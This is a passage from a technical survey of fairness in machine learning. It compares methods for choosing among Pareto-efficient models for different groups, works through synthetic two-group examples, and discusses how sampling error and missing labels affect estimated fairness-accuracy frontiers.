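The dot product in the third step is the rate at which unfairness changes as that group's weight rises, according to the same second-derivative formula. In the worked example, with the squared gap as the measure, v is (13.6, 0) at t = 0.4, y = 0. The dot products are 10.88 for A and −43.52 for B, so the algorithm moves weight from A to B until B's weight is 0.625. Like the method of Ma and colleagues, the algorithm uses H only in products with vectors.

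Tanji and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, a bound on the average squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of steps. They assume that the fairness measure is smooth and that the weighted loss is strongly convex, which is true of standard linear models with a penalty on large parameters. A second version uses random batches of data, and part of its error shrinks only if the batches get larger.

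The proof guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be the fairest efficient model. When Tanji and colleagues plotted unfairness against the group weights on real data, the curves had several local minima. With two groups, a designer can check for local minima by trying a grid of weights.

The main test compared BADR with four other ways of setting the weights, which also give efficient models. For classification, it used 102 samples of American employment and commuting records, with men and women as the groups and individual fairness as the measure. For regression, it used four datasets, with ten random splits each and demographic parity as the measure. The table shows average results on test data, and lower is better in every column except accuracy.

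| Group weights | Classification accuracy | Classification unfairness | Regression error | Regression unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADR | 76.3% | 0.295 | 2.56 | 0.867 |
| Equal | 76.4% | 0.343 | 2.51 | 1.097 |
| Inversely proportional to group size | 76.3% | 0.347 | 2.52 | 1.094 |
| Minimax | 76.3% | 0.337 | 2.53 | 1.073 |
| All on one group, whichever is fairest | 75.9% | 0.318 | 2.68 | 1.024 |

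BADR was 13% less unfair than minimax in classification and 19% less unfair in regression, with very little loss of accuracy. We would expect some advantage, since BADR is the only method compared that can choose any weights to suit the measure, but the advantage persisted on new data. Its size seems to depend on the data and the groups. In a larger comparison on employment records alone, with many groupings, equal weights did about as well as BADR on individual fairness.

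The table does not include a model with a fairness penalty. Such a model might have been fairer than BADR's, because it does not have to be on the front, as in the example with the curved Pareto set. The results are evidence that the choice among efficient models matters for fairness, but not that efficient models are as fair as inefficient ones.

The computing resources needed depend on the version. The software package that accompanies the paper includes a two-loop method for small problems that solves the inner problem in full each time. On a laptop with 32 GB of memory, it ran out of memory at 25,000 records, so larger datasets need the version with random batches.

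### Targets that weighted sums cannot reach

Both BADR and Roy and colleagues' method find models by minimising weighted sums, so they cannot be relied on when the front has dents. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient First-Order Optimization on the Pareto Set*, illustrate this with a single parameter x and the losses

- loss 1: 1 − e^(−(x − 1)²)
- loss 2: 1 − e^(−(x + 1)²)

The designer wants five times loss 1 to equal four times loss 2, which happens at about x = 0.095. That model is Pareto efficient, and some weights make the two gradients cancel there. But both losses curve downwards at that point, so it is a local maximum of the weighted sum, and gradient descent moves away from it.

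Their method, FOOPS, measures inefficiency directly. For any model, it considers

merit = the largest amount by which some other model improves every objective at once

A model's merit is the maximum over other models of the minimum over objectives of (this model's loss − the other model's loss). It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the model is weakly efficient, meaning that no other model is better on every objective. In the worked example, the merit is y² when t is between 0 and 2, because setting y to 0 lowers both groups' losses by y² and no other change lowers both by more.

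A designer can then minimise unfairness plus a large multiple of the merit, which penalises inefficiency instead of the usual unfairness. With the squared gap as the measure of unfairness, the objective in the worked example is (5 − 4t)² + γy², where γ is the strength of the penalty, and its minimum is the equal-loss point. Descent on this objective cannot stall in either of the ways that ordinary common descent can, because reducing the first term moves the solution towards equal losses and reducing the second moves it towards the front.

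The merit is hard to calculate because it requires finding the best alternative model. The merit is also not smooth, since the objective with the smallest improvement can change abruptly. FOOPS replaces the minimum over objectives with a smooth approximation and adds a term that keeps the alternative model close to the current one. With two losses and a smoothing setting of 0.01, the approximation to the minimum is off by at most 0.007. An inner loop then trains the alternative model, and an outer loop updates the current model by one step. The method needs only first derivatives.

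Chen and colleagues prove that the result approximately satisfies the standard conditions for an optimum of the smoothed problem. Besides smoothness, they assume a Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition, which limits how far a point can be from the minimum when its gradient is small. The losses don't have to be convex, but some of the results that link the smoothed problem to weak efficiency need a property close to convexity.

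In one experiment, they adapted a speech recognition model to English and Chinese, using the squared difference between the two languages' losses as a fairness preference. The table gives the error rates in percent. FERERO is an earlier method that treats equality as a constraint.

| Method | English | Chinese | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 7.3 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| Weighted sum | 6.8 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
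| FERERO | 5.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| FOOPS | 5.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

FOOPS made far fewer errors than the weighted sum in both languages, but it barely reduced the gap between the languages. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it did less well on the fairness preference. They saw the same pattern on image data, where FOOPS reached lower losses but matched the designer's preferences less well. This fits the design, since a large penalty on inefficiency leaves the preference with little influence until the model is close to the front. FERERO was as good on average and fairer, so the added complexity of FOOPS did not improve fairness on this task.

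Tang and Lu (2026), in *ParetoM³*, propose a method that avoids both the smoothing and the inner loop. It uses the original merit and simultaneously updates the model, the alternative model and a set of weights that picks out the objective with the smallest improvement. It also keeps a moving average of each and pulls the updates towards that average, which prevents large swings.

Tang and Lu prove that the method reaches an approximately stationary point, which is also approximately weakly efficient if the penalty is strong enough. In the favourable case where the exponent in their main condition is one half, doubling the penalty cuts the bound on the remaining merit to a quarter but quadruples the bound on the number of steps.

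Their main condition is again of the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz type, but it applies to every weighted sum of the losses. Wherever the gradient of a weighted sum is close to zero, the sum must be close to its lowest possible value. This is more restrictive than it looks, because every Pareto stationary model must then minimise some weighted sum, so the front cannot have dents.

But the benchmark on which Tang and Lu first tested the method, a 20-parameter version of the two exponential losses above, has such a dent. At the origin, the gradients cancel with equal weights and the two losses average 0.63, but at the best model for either loss they average only 0.49. ParetoM³ was the only one of five methods that consistently reached the preferred points on this benchmark, so it can work in cases the theorem doesn't cover.

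None of Tang and Lu's main experiments involves groups of people. The closest is a test on river-flow data from eight sites, which treats the prediction error at each site as an objective. When errors were weighted by the designer's preferences, ParetoM³ had the lowest and most stable errors across the sites. They also trained a small language model on two sets of mathematics problems with equal priority. The model answered 60.4% and 36.2% correctly when trained with ParetoM³, compared with 58.9% and 34.9% when trained with a weighted sum.

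### Choosing a method

| Method | Target | Main assumption | Guarantee | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APStar | minimax point | weighted sums reach the whole front | a rule for where better weights lie | new best model after each change of weights |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | lowest worst-case weighted loss | convex losses | efficient if the losses are strictly convex | weights and model can change together |
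| PB-PDO | chosen ratio of objectives | smooth objectives | none for the switching rules | one run per ratio, first derivatives |
| Roy and colleagues' method | any smooth preference | strongly convex losses | approximately stationary on the Pareto set | near-complete training each round, second derivatives |
| BADR | any smooth fairness measure | strongly convex losses | approximately stationary on the Pareto set | one loop, products with second derivatives |
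| FOOPS | any smooth preference | Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition on the smoothed merit | approximate optimum conditions for the smoothed problem | two loops and a second model, first derivatives |
| ParetoM³ | any smooth preference | Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz condition on weighted sums | approximately stationary and weakly efficient | one loop and a second model, first derivatives |

The choice depends first on the fairness measure. If it is the worst group's loss, reweighting is enough, and the methods that use second derivatives or a second model require more computation for no clear benefit. If it is a gap in selection rates or another measure that the group losses do not determine, BADR has the best direct evidence, but that evidence covers only linear models. All four general methods need a smooth approximation of the rates.

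The theory behind FOOPS and ParetoM³ is better suited to neural networks, but the speech experiment is the only fairness test of either method, and FOOPS did poorly in it. Both methods also train a second model of the same size, which roughly doubles the memory needed for parameters.

With two groups and a linear model, a grid of 101 weights may be the best choice. It takes 101 short training runs, works for non-smooth measures, and shows the local minima where BADR could stop.

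## What synthetic two-group problems show

On real data, nobody knows where the front is, so researchers can only compare one method's models with another's. In an artificial population, the researcher decides how features, groups and outcomes arise, and can calculate the lowest achievable losses. The researcher can then measure inequality between groups separately from avoidable loss. In the worked example, one stall has group losses of 0.09 and 3.89, and the other has a loss of 2.5625 for both groups. The formulas show that the first stall is on the front, despite the large gap between groups, and that the second stall's losses are higher than necessary.

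### A front with no equal-loss point

Martinez and colleagues built a problem with two groups and a single feature, x, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each group. The probability of a positive label jumps at a cut-off value of x.

| Group | Mean of x | Cut-off | Yes below the cut-off | Yes above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisier | −0.5 | −0.25 | 30% | 70% |
| Clearer | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5% | 95% |

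The model can be any function of x, but it does not take a person's group as input. The objectives are the two groups' squared errors. With these settings, the formula for the best shared prediction gives the following points on the front.

| Efficient model | Noisier group's loss | Clearer group's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the clearer group | 0.335 | 0.048 |
| Equal weights | 0.238 | 0.076 |
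| Best for the noisier group | 0.210 | 0.173 |

The noisier group has the higher loss even under its own best model, so no efficient model gives the two groups equal losses, and the minimax point is the last row. Equalising the losses from there would mean levelling down, by raising the clearer group's loss from 0.173 to 0.210.

Martinez and colleagues plot the results of ordinary training and of training with balanced groups, and neither reaches the minimax point. Changing the group sizes would not alter this, because training reaches that point only when the clearer group has a weight of zero.

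Whether balanced training has failed depends on the fairness criterion. Moving from equal weights to the minimax point lowers the noisier group's loss by 0.028 and raises the clearer group's by 0.097. With equal weights, each group's loss is 0.028 above its own minimum, so balanced training reaches the minimax regret point exactly. A designer who knows the true front can measure how far a model is from each of these points, but still has to choose between them.

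### Three groups and a search over weights

The same paper tests APStar, which moves weight towards the worst-off groups, on three groups of equal size. Their means are −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and their cut-offs are −0.25, 0 and 0.25. The probability of a yes is 10% for values below a group's cut-off. For values above it, the probability is 90% in the first two groups and 80% in the third.

To test the search for weights without errors from training, Martinez and colleagues calculated the best model for each set of weights from the formula and found the correct weights separately with a grid search. Over five randomised runs, APStar's weights and losses approached the correct values. They then replaced the formula with a neural network trained on samples, and the errors shrank as the number of samples increased.

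They describe this as a problem in which all three losses can be equal, but the published settings do not quite allow that. The formula gives losses of about 0.12, 0.11 and 0.17 under ordinary training and about 0.14, 0.13 and 0.14 at the minimax point, where about a third of the weight is on the first group, two-thirds on the third and none on the middle one. The middle group's cut-off lies between the other two, so a compromise between them works fairly well for it. Either the settings contain a misprint or the final losses were only nearly equal. Either way, the grid search supplies the target, so the test of convergence is still useful.

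Another of their experiments compares two ways to build a model for given weights: training a single network on everyone, or estimating each group's probabilities separately and combining them with the formula. The data had two equally likely groups, one feature and either 4,000 or 9,000 training records. When the feature had the same meaning in both groups, the single network did better, especially with fewer records, because each group's data helped it predict the other's outcomes. This advantage shrank as the groups' values of the feature moved further apart. When the feature had the same distribution in both groups but different meanings, neither approach was clearly better.

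### What strict equality costs

In *What is Fair?* (2019), Balashankar, Lees and colleagues use a simpler problem to argue against strict equality. Their classifier uses one feature and assigns the positive label to everyone above a threshold. Moving the threshold gives different pairs of accuracies for the two groups.

| Threshold | Group A's accuracy | Group B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best with equal accuracies | 0.60 | 0.60 |
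| Efficient compromise | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Best for A | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Best for B | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The compromise is better for both groups than equality. To choose it, Balashankar and colleagues measure how far each group falls short of its own best:

Pareto error = 1 − (group's accuracy ÷ group's best accuracy)

The goal is to find an efficient model whose errors on groups A and B are small and similar. The errors are 14% for A and 18% for B at the compromise, compared with 28% and 22% under strict equality.

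However, most of the apparent loss of accuracy from equalising the groups comes from allowing only one fixed threshold. Suppose the designer uses A's best threshold for a randomly chosen third of people and B's best threshold for the rest. Both groups then have an expected accuracy of about 0.70, far above the compromise's 0.60. Using A's best threshold for 40% of people gives 0.71 for A and 0.68 for B, which also dominates the compromise. The compromise therefore lies in a non-convex part of the front. If randomised decisions are unacceptable, the loss is real, but it comes from ruling out randomisation.

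The second illustration is more convincing. It has four groups, two of which are at chance accuracy at every threshold, while the other two become more accurate as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 4, all four groups are at chance and so have equal accuracy. At 9 or above, each group reaches its own best accuracy. Randomising cannot help, because two groups can never do better than chance and equality therefore requires lowering the other two to chance as well.

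### Limits calculated without a model

Kim, Chen and Talwalkar (2020), in *FACT*, study the trade-off without training a model at all. They describe a classifier by eight numbers, which are the true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives in each of two groups. Accuracy and many fairness measures are simple functions of these numbers. A computer can therefore search over the numbers directly, keeping the total of yes and no labels in each group fixed, to minimise

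(error rate)² + λ × (fairness violation)²

Kim and colleagues apply this method to synthetic and real data to compare how much different fairness conditions limit accuracy, separately and in combination.

In the earlier loan example, 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and B is 20% of applicants. When the fairness condition is equal approval rates, Kim and colleagues measure its violation as the gap in rates multiplied by both groups' shares of applicants. When λ is 1, the best solution has an error rate of 2.3% and a gap of 18 percentage points. When λ is 10, the error rate is 5.2% and the gap is 4 points. As λ grows, the error rate approaches 6% and the gap approaches zero. If the condition is equal opportunity instead, the error rate can be zero for any λ.

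These limits depend only on how many people in each group have each label. The search doesn't use the features, so it can always choose a perfect classifier when the fairness condition allows one. It therefore detects conflicts between a fairness condition and the groups' rates of yes labels, but misses those that arise because people are hard to predict. Kim and colleagues also have a version that accounts for some of that difficulty by using constraints from a particular trained model.

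### The shape of the front

Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, used simulations to study the shape of the average-gap front when the model predicts a number. They measure the gap between the groups' predictions, not their losses, by sorting each group's predictions from lowest to highest and comparing the two groups at the same rank. The gap can be the average, root-mean-square or largest difference across ranks.

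For squared error and two groups, Wang and colleagues derive the best adjustment when the model knows each person's group. If the gap is the root-mean-square difference, the best adjustment shrinks the difference at every rank by the same factor. It follows that

average loss = lowest loss + (A's share × B's share) × (original gap − new gap)²

This is the same kind of curve as the average-gap front in the worked example. Halving the gap lowers average performance by a quarter as much as removing it does, and the last part of the reduction lowers it the most.

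The first simulated population has two groups of equal size and five correlated features, two of which have no effect on the outcome. The groups' average outcomes are 1 and 3, their slopes differ slightly, and the random noise has variance 1. In each of 50 repetitions, Wang and colleagues simulated 2,000 people. They trained a separate random forest (an average of many decision trees) for each group on 40% of the data, fitted the adjustment on another 30% and tested it on the rest. The second population is the same except that members of one group have 3 added to their outcome if their first feature is above 1.

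The table shows the test results when the permitted gap was half the original one.

| Gap measure | First population: squared error | First population: gap | Second population: squared error | Second population: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 1.56 | 1.02 | 1.72 | 1.27 |
| Root-mean-square difference | 1.55 | 1.07 | 1.75 | 1.38 |
| Largest difference | 1.39 | 2.46 | 1.42 | 3.80 |

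With the root-mean-square measure, this limit removed almost half of the gap in the first population and lowered average performance by about a quarter as much as full equality does, as the formula predicts.

The settings also make it possible to calculate how far the trained models were from the front. In the first population, the true front runs from a gap of 2 with a squared error of 1 to no gap with a squared error of 2. At a gap of 1.07, the lowest possible error is about 1.22, so the measured error of 1.55 is 0.33 above the minimum. The forests probably account for most of this excess, since each had only about 400 training records. A researcher with real data could easily mistake it for error caused by narrowing the gap.

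The rows of the table are not comparable, because each limit is half of a different original gap. The largest difference is also unreliable in samples of this size, because it depends on a few people with extreme values. In the first population, the true difference is close to 2 at almost every rank, but the largest difference on test data was still 2.46 after the adjustment. Limiting the largest difference can be useful, however, when the groups differ mainly at one end. In a typical run on the second population, this limit left about 62% of ranks unchanged.

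Wang and colleagues also simulated three groups, with 20%, 30% and 50% of the population and average outcomes of 1, 3 and 5. They ran only one simulation of this case. The squared error was 3.67 with the strictest limit, 1.78 with half the original gap and 1.14 with the loosest limit, compared with true minimums of 3.44, 1.57 and 1.

To halve the original gap between the groups' predictions, the ideal solution raises the smallest group's predictions by 1.43, lowers the largest group's by 0.57 and leaves the middle group's unchanged. The simulation came close, with shifts of 1.58 and 0.54. The smallest group's predictions move furthest because its errors add least to the average loss. Without any adjustment, all three groups would ideally have a loss of 1. The ideal adjustment raises the loss to 3.04 for the smallest group and 1.33 for the largest, so bringing the groups' predictions closer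 together makes their losses much less equal.

In a single yes-or-no simulation with 4,000 people, Wang and colleagues limited the largest difference between the groups' scores. Reducing it from 1.93 to 1.26 lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.6%. The strictest limit reduced the difference to 0.32 and accuracy to 70.2%. Accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points per unit of difference removed in the first reduction and by an average of 4.0 over the full reduction, so this curve was much straighter. The formula for squared error does not apply to accuracy, which changes only when a score crosses the cut-off.

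### Comparing whole fronts

Liu and Vicente used synthetic data to compare complete fronts. They generated 20 datasets of 2,000 people from the same distributions. They made yes and no labels equally likely, drew two features from bell-shaped distributions and assigned each person to a group at random with weighted probabilities. Their three-parameter logistic regression did not receive the group as an input. They minimized two convex objectives, the model's loss and the squared covariance between group and score.

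One experiment compared PF-SMG, which improves a list of models together, with a method that used 1,500 evenly spaced caps on the covariance. One measure, purity, is the share of a method's models that remain after pooling both methods' models and deleting the dominated ones. Suppose the first method produces loss pairs of (1, 5), (2, 4) and (4, 2), and the second produces (2, 3) and (4, 2.5). The remaining pairs are (1, 5), (2, 3) and (4, 2), so the first method has a purity of two-thirds and the second has a purity of one-half.

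Purity compares the methods only with each other. In this example, the scores would be the same if the true front were one unit lower everywhere. A convex problem with three parameters is easy to solve almost exactly, so Liu and Vicente could have measured the distance to the true front instead. They also report the synthetic results together with those from 20 real datasets, so it is unclear whether the caps had slightly higher purity on the synthetic data alone.

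### Fairness without group labels

Most of these methods require each person's group label during training. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) drops this requirement. A neural network learns to sort people into groups, and each group gets its own logistic regression. The aim is for each group to do at least as well with its own classifier as with one trained on everyone or with another group's.

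Their synthetic population has 20,000 people. Each has two hidden traits, s₁ and s₂, and a label, y, all of which are either +1 or −1. The two visible features follow bell curves with standard deviation 0.3 and means of

- s₁ + 0.4 × s₁ × s₂ × y for the first feature
- s₂ + 0.4 × s₁ × s₂ × y for the second feature

Cai and colleagues compared their method with a single classifier for everyone, separate classifiers for the two values of s₁, and separate classifiers for the two values of s₂. Their method had the highest accuracy and the highest share of people for whom no other classifier did better.

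The design makes this win easy. If the traits and label are independent and balanced, people labeled yes and people labeled no have the same average features, both overall and within each value of s₁ or s₂ alone. The best logistic regression would therefore give everyone a probability of 50% in all three comparisons. Splitting on both traits at once would allow about 97% accuracy in each of the four subgroups, but Cai and colleagues did not test that split on the synthetic data.

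The learned groups may also correspond only weakly to the hidden traits. The sorting network is much more flexible than a logistic regression, so it could put everyone it predicts to be a yes in one group and everyone else in the other. Two classifiers, one that always predicted yes and one that always predicted no, would then be enough. The test shows that the method can find useful structure without group labels, but not that it protects the four subgroups, because Cai and colleagues measure fairness only for the groups the network creates.

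### Training paths and end points

Of these experiments, only the three-group test of APStar follows a path, but it tracks the weights, and the model is already optimal at every step. The others compare final models, finished fronts or sets of possible decisions. Kamani and colleagues traced the parameters during training in their two-objective example, but those objectives were not the losses of groups of people.

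In the problem with the noisier and clearer groups, the optimization path can greatly affect the final losses. Suppose the model makes one prediction for x below −0.25, one for x above 0.25 and one for the values in between. If all three predictions start at 0.5, both groups start with a loss of 0.25. MGDA, which computes directions that lower both losses, then follows the noisier group's gradient almost all the way. With small steps, it ends at losses of about 0.210 and 0.171, almost exactly the minimax point. If it starts from the equal-weights model instead, it does not move, because that model is already efficient.

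In the main worked example, MGDA favoured group A because A was close to its own best model and so had the shorter gradient. Here, the noisier group has the shorter gradient because there is less to learn about it. MGDA can therefore help or harm the worse-off group, and a plot of final models from only one kind of starting point would not show this.

### What the designs leave out

These problems have one to five features, which can exaggerate the conflict between groups. In the problem with the noisier and clearer groups, guessing a person's group from x is right 69% of the time if the groups are equally large. With 25 independent features of the same kind, it would be right 99% of the time. A flexible model could then treat the groups almost separately, and most of the conflict would disappear.

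Except in the test by Cai and colleagues, the researcher also knows everyone's group. Real records of group membership contain mistakes. If, in the main worked example, one group label in ten were wrong at random, the measured gap would be about two-thirds of the true gap.

The labels in these problems can be noisy, but they are never biased or wrongly recorded. This matters most for the minimax point. Suppose the noisier group's true probabilities of a yes are 5% and 95%, like the clearer group's, but 28% of its labels are wrong. Its records would look exactly like those in the original problem. The minimax model fitted to those records would raise the clearer group's loss to lower the noisier group's, leaving the clearer group worse off, with true losses of 0.173 for the clearer group and 0.110 for the noisier one. With correct labels, equal weights would give both groups a loss of 0.083.

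Most of the designs also use convex losses or calculate the best model directly. Weighted sums can then reach the whole front, and training cannot get stuck in a local minimum where both groups have higher losses. A method that does well on these problems has therefore not been tested on one of the main difficulties of training a neural network.

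## How well a front can be estimated from finite data

A front plotted from real data is an estimate. It depends on which people are in the sample, which class of models the researchers consider, and how well their search finds the best models in that class.

Sampling error is largest for small groups. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 20% on group B, and the test data contain 50 members of B. The standard error of the measured rate, which is its typical distance from the true rate, is

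√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.057

The standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so about 95% of such samples would give an error rate between 10% and 30%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 members of B.

Neighbouring points on a plotted front often differ by less than 5.7 percentage points. In the heart data that Liu and Vicente used, the smaller group had 87 people. Its accuracy ranged from 85.1% to 94.3% across five points on the front, so neighbours differed by 2.3 percentage points on average. If the group's true accuracy were 90%, an estimate from 87 test cases would have a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points.

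Comparing two models is more precise when both are tested on the same people, because neither gets an easier sample. Suppose the models have true error rates of 20% and 18% on group B and disagree on 6% of the group. If both are tested on the same 50 people from group B, the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 7.8 if each is tested on its own sample of 50. Even 3.5 points is larger than the true difference of 2 points.

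The measured size of the gap is also too large on average, because chance differences in either direction count as unfairness. If a model's true error rate is 20% for both groups, and the test data contain 200 members of A and 50 of B, the measured gap averages about 5 points. Testing ten times as many members of A would reduce this only to about 4.6.

### Fronts that look too good or too bad

If a designer uses the same data to measure models and to choose the best ones, the front looks better than it is. Suppose 20 models all have a true error rate of 20% on group B, and the designer tests them on 50 people from that group. If the models' mistakes were independent, the lowest measured error rate would average about 10%. If the designer retested the model with that rate on 50 new people, its error rate would average 20%. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is usually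 smaller, but deleting dominated models always favours models that scored well by chance.

The usual remedy is to choose models on one part of the data and measure them on another. Some of the chosen models may be dominated on the test data. The designer should still report them, because deleting them would mean using the test data to select models.

An imperfect search has the opposite effect and makes the front look too bad. If training in the worked example always stopped at y = 0.3, every plotted loss would be 0.09 too high, and no amount of test data would reveal the error. A narrow class of models also makes the front look too bad if the designer wants to know what any model could achieve. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, so a plotted front may lie on either side of the true one.

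### How a finite training sample moves the front

Even a perfect search finds the best model for the training sample, which is rarely the best for the population. Fallah and colleagues calculate the effect for linear regression with two groups. Let β_A and β_B be the coefficients that predict best for each group, and let Σ_A and Σ_B be matrices of the average products of each group's features. With a weight of w on B and 1 − w on A, the best shared coefficients are

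β = ((1 − w)Σ_A + wΣ_B)⁻¹ ((1 − w)Σ_A β_A + wΣ_B β_B)

A designer has only estimates of these quantities, so each person's prediction differs from the ideal shared one by some amount c. Let s be the ideal shared prediction minus the prediction from the group's own best model. Then

change in a group's loss = average of c² + 2 × average of (c × s)

The c × s terms cancel in the weighted sum of the two groups' changes in loss, because the ideal model already minimises the weighted loss. Sampling error therefore always raises the weighted loss, but it can lower one group's loss while raising the other's.

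With equal weights, the ideal model in the worked example has t = 1 and y = 0, and its losses are 1 for A and 2 for B. If sampling error moves t to 1.1, A's loss rises by 0.21 and B's falls by 0.19. The weighted loss rises by only 0.01, so a designer who tracked only the weighted loss would miss the much larger changes for A and B.

The average size of the effect depends on what the designer knows. Suppose the designer knows Σ_A and Σ_B, perhaps because a lender has an application form for everyone but repayment records for only some. Fallah and colleagues prove that the best method in the worst case is to fit each group separately and combine the results with the formula for β. If the two matrices are equal and the samples are large, the expected rise in the weighted loss is roughly

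d × ((1 − w)² σ_A² ÷ n_A + w² σ_B² ÷ n_B)

Here d is the number of coefficients, n is the number of training records for a group, and σ² is that group's noise variance. In the worked example, d is 2, group A has no noise, and group B has a noise variance of 1. With equal weights and 50 training records from group B, the expected rise is about 0.01. A typical error in t is about 0.07, which moves the two groups' losses by about 0.14 in opposite directions.

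If the designer has to estimate Σ_A and Σ_B as well, differences between the groups add to the error. Suppose the worked example's training sample has 200 members of A and 50 of B, and the sampled members of B happen to have higher values of the useless feature z. B's outcomes are also higher, so the regression gives z a positive weight. Chance differences like this add about 0.006 to each group's loss on average. If the groups' average outcomes were three times as far apart, they would add nine times as much.

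How a designer should divide a fixed data-collection budget between the groups depends on the source of error. If the feature matrices are equal, the designer can limit the error from noisy outcomes by making each group's number of records proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its noise. For example, if the groups have equal weights and the noise in B has twice the standard deviation of the noise in A, two-thirds of the records should come from B. To limit the error from unknown feature matrices, the designer should collect the same number of records from each group. The more the groups' best coefficients differ, the closer the best design is to equal numbers.

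Simulation results were consistent with this. In a setting with known matrices, the predicted best share for one group was 73%, and the lowest loss occurred at 71%. With unknown matrices, the best share got closer to one half as the difference between the groups' coefficients grew.

Even with equal numbers of records from each group, estimation error can raise one group's loss more than the other's. The groups share a model, so records from either group improve the estimate for both. If the groups' feature matrices are equal and the designer knows them, both groups' losses rise by the same expected amount, even if one group has far fewer records. In a simulation with 15 features and 30 records per group, the group with more varied features had the larger rise in loss. The fitted models also tended to be nearer the middle of the front than expected from the designer's weights.

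Designers often choose their weights after seeing the whole front. Fallah and colleagues prove a bound that covers all weights at once, so it remains valid after such a choice. With high probability, the distance between the fitted model's true losses and the ideal ones is at most a constant multiplied by

√(k ÷ n_A) + k ÷ n_A + √(k ÷ n_B) + k ÷ n_B

where k is d plus a term that grows slowly as the designer asks for more certainty. With 2 coefficients, 10,000 records on A, 400 on B and a failure probability of about 5%, B's terms make up about 85% of the total. The constant depends on unknown properties of the population, so the bound is more useful for planning a sample than for drawing error bars. The designer also still needs new data to measure the fitted models' losses.

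### Testing claims about a front

*Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) provides statistical tests for yes-or-no decisions. It uses Liang and colleagues' frontier, where the objectives are the two groups' losses and the gap between them.

Liu and Molinari's method estimates how much a yes or a no would add to each group's loss for people with given features. For any pair of weights, the best rule picks the decision that adds less to the weighted loss. Averaging these smaller amounts over everyone gives the lowest weighted loss that any rule can achieve. In the worked example, this minimum is 1.5 for equal weights, so no model's group losses can average less than that. The minimums for all pairs of weights, including negative ones, outline the whole set of achievable losses. Liu and Molinari also work out how the sampling errors in these minimums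 vary together, which lets them set the rate of false alarms in large samples.

One test concerns whether a designer should ban group membership as an input. It compares the groups' losses under each group's own best rule and computes

(A's loss − B's loss under A's best rule) × (A's loss − B's loss under B's best rule)

In the worked example, the product is (0 − 5) × (4 − 1) = −15, which is negative, so the problem is group-balanced. Liang and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition, a ban then makes every point of the frontier worse. If B's fixed loss is 5, the product is (0 − 9) × (4 − 5) = 9. The test rejects the hypothesis that the product is zero or positive only if the estimate is clearly negative. If it does not reject, there is not enough evidence to conclude that a ban is harmful, but it may still be.

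Another test checks whether an existing algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative. The null hypothesis is that the algorithm is on the frontier. If so, a straight line can separate the achievable loss pairs from all the pairs that would improve on the algorithm. The test rejects this hypothesis if the estimated sets overlap too much for any line to separate them. For example, the model at t = 1, y = 1 has losses of 2 and 3. It is not on the frontier, because the achievable pair (1, 2) improves on it. No achievable pair improves on (1, 2), so that pair is on the frontier.

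At the 5% level, the test wrongly rejects an algorithm that is on the frontier at most about 5% of the time in large samples. With few minority cases, it may miss a much better alternative. A model trained on finite data almost always falls slightly short of the frontier, so with a large enough test sample, the test would reject nearly every trained model. A court would therefore need to know the size of the possible improvement as well as the test result.

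Liu and Molinari also estimate the distance from an algorithm to the fairest point on the frontier. For the ordinary model in the worked example, that distance is about 2.44, from losses of (0.16, 3.56) to (1.5625, 1.5625). This is how far the designer would have to move to equalise the losses. Because the move raises group A's loss, the distance does not measure how much both groups could gain.

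The 2024 tests assume that the features vary smoothly, so Liu and Molinari suggest adding a little random noise to features that take only a few values. Their 2025 revision uses machine learning to estimate the losses and corrects for the resulting bias. They applied the method to algorithms for hospital care management and found alternatives on the frontier that were both fairer and more accurate.

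### Outcomes seen only for some people

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues extended the tests to the selective-labels problem, where outcomes such as loan repayment are known only for approved applicants.

They first allow any pattern of missing outcomes, using the error rate as the loss and the difference in selection rates as the gap. Only the error rate depends on the outcomes. Suppose 100 people in group B applied for loans, and the lender approved 60 and refused 40. A new rule makes 9 mistakes on the 60 approved applicants, whose outcomes are known, and could make anywhere from 0 to 40 on the refused applicants. Its error rate in group B is therefore between 9% and 49%.

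An alternative rule can still be clearly better than the first. Suppose it selects the same number of people, differs from the first rule only for types of applicant whom the lender always approved, and makes 6 mistakes instead of 9 on the known outcomes. Its error rate is between 6% and 46%, which overlaps almost completely with the first rule's range. But both rules make the same decisions about the people with missing outcomes, so the alternative is 3 points better whatever those outcomes are.

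Comparing the two ranges alone would miss this, so Liu and colleagues assess an algorithm and its competitors under the same assumed outcomes and check whether any possible set of outcomes would put the algorithm on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair under every possible set of outcomes. If some would, they cannot tell from the data whether the algorithm is on the frontier without further assumptions.

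Designers usually also assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same recorded features, those with known outcomes are no different on average from those without. Each type of person must also have some chance of having their outcome observed. The designer can then correct the estimated error rate by giving more weight to types of people whose outcomes are less often known.

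Suppose a lender has 100 clear applicants and 100 unclear ones, and knows the outcomes for 90 of the clear and 20 of the unclear. A model makes 9 mistakes on the 90 clear applicants and 8 on the 20 unclear ones. The raw error rate is 17 out of 110, or 15.5%. The weighted rate is the average of 10% and 40%, or 25%, because the two groups are the same size.

Under this assumption, Liu and colleagues can estimate the frontier for any choice of losses, draw a confidence region around it and test for a less discriminatory alternative. But the assumption fails if loan officers relied on something missing from the records, such as an interview. The correction also makes the estimate noisier, because each known outcome for an unclear applicant here represents five people. Liu and colleagues are still preparing software and applications to real data.

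### Estimating the best trade-off from soft labels

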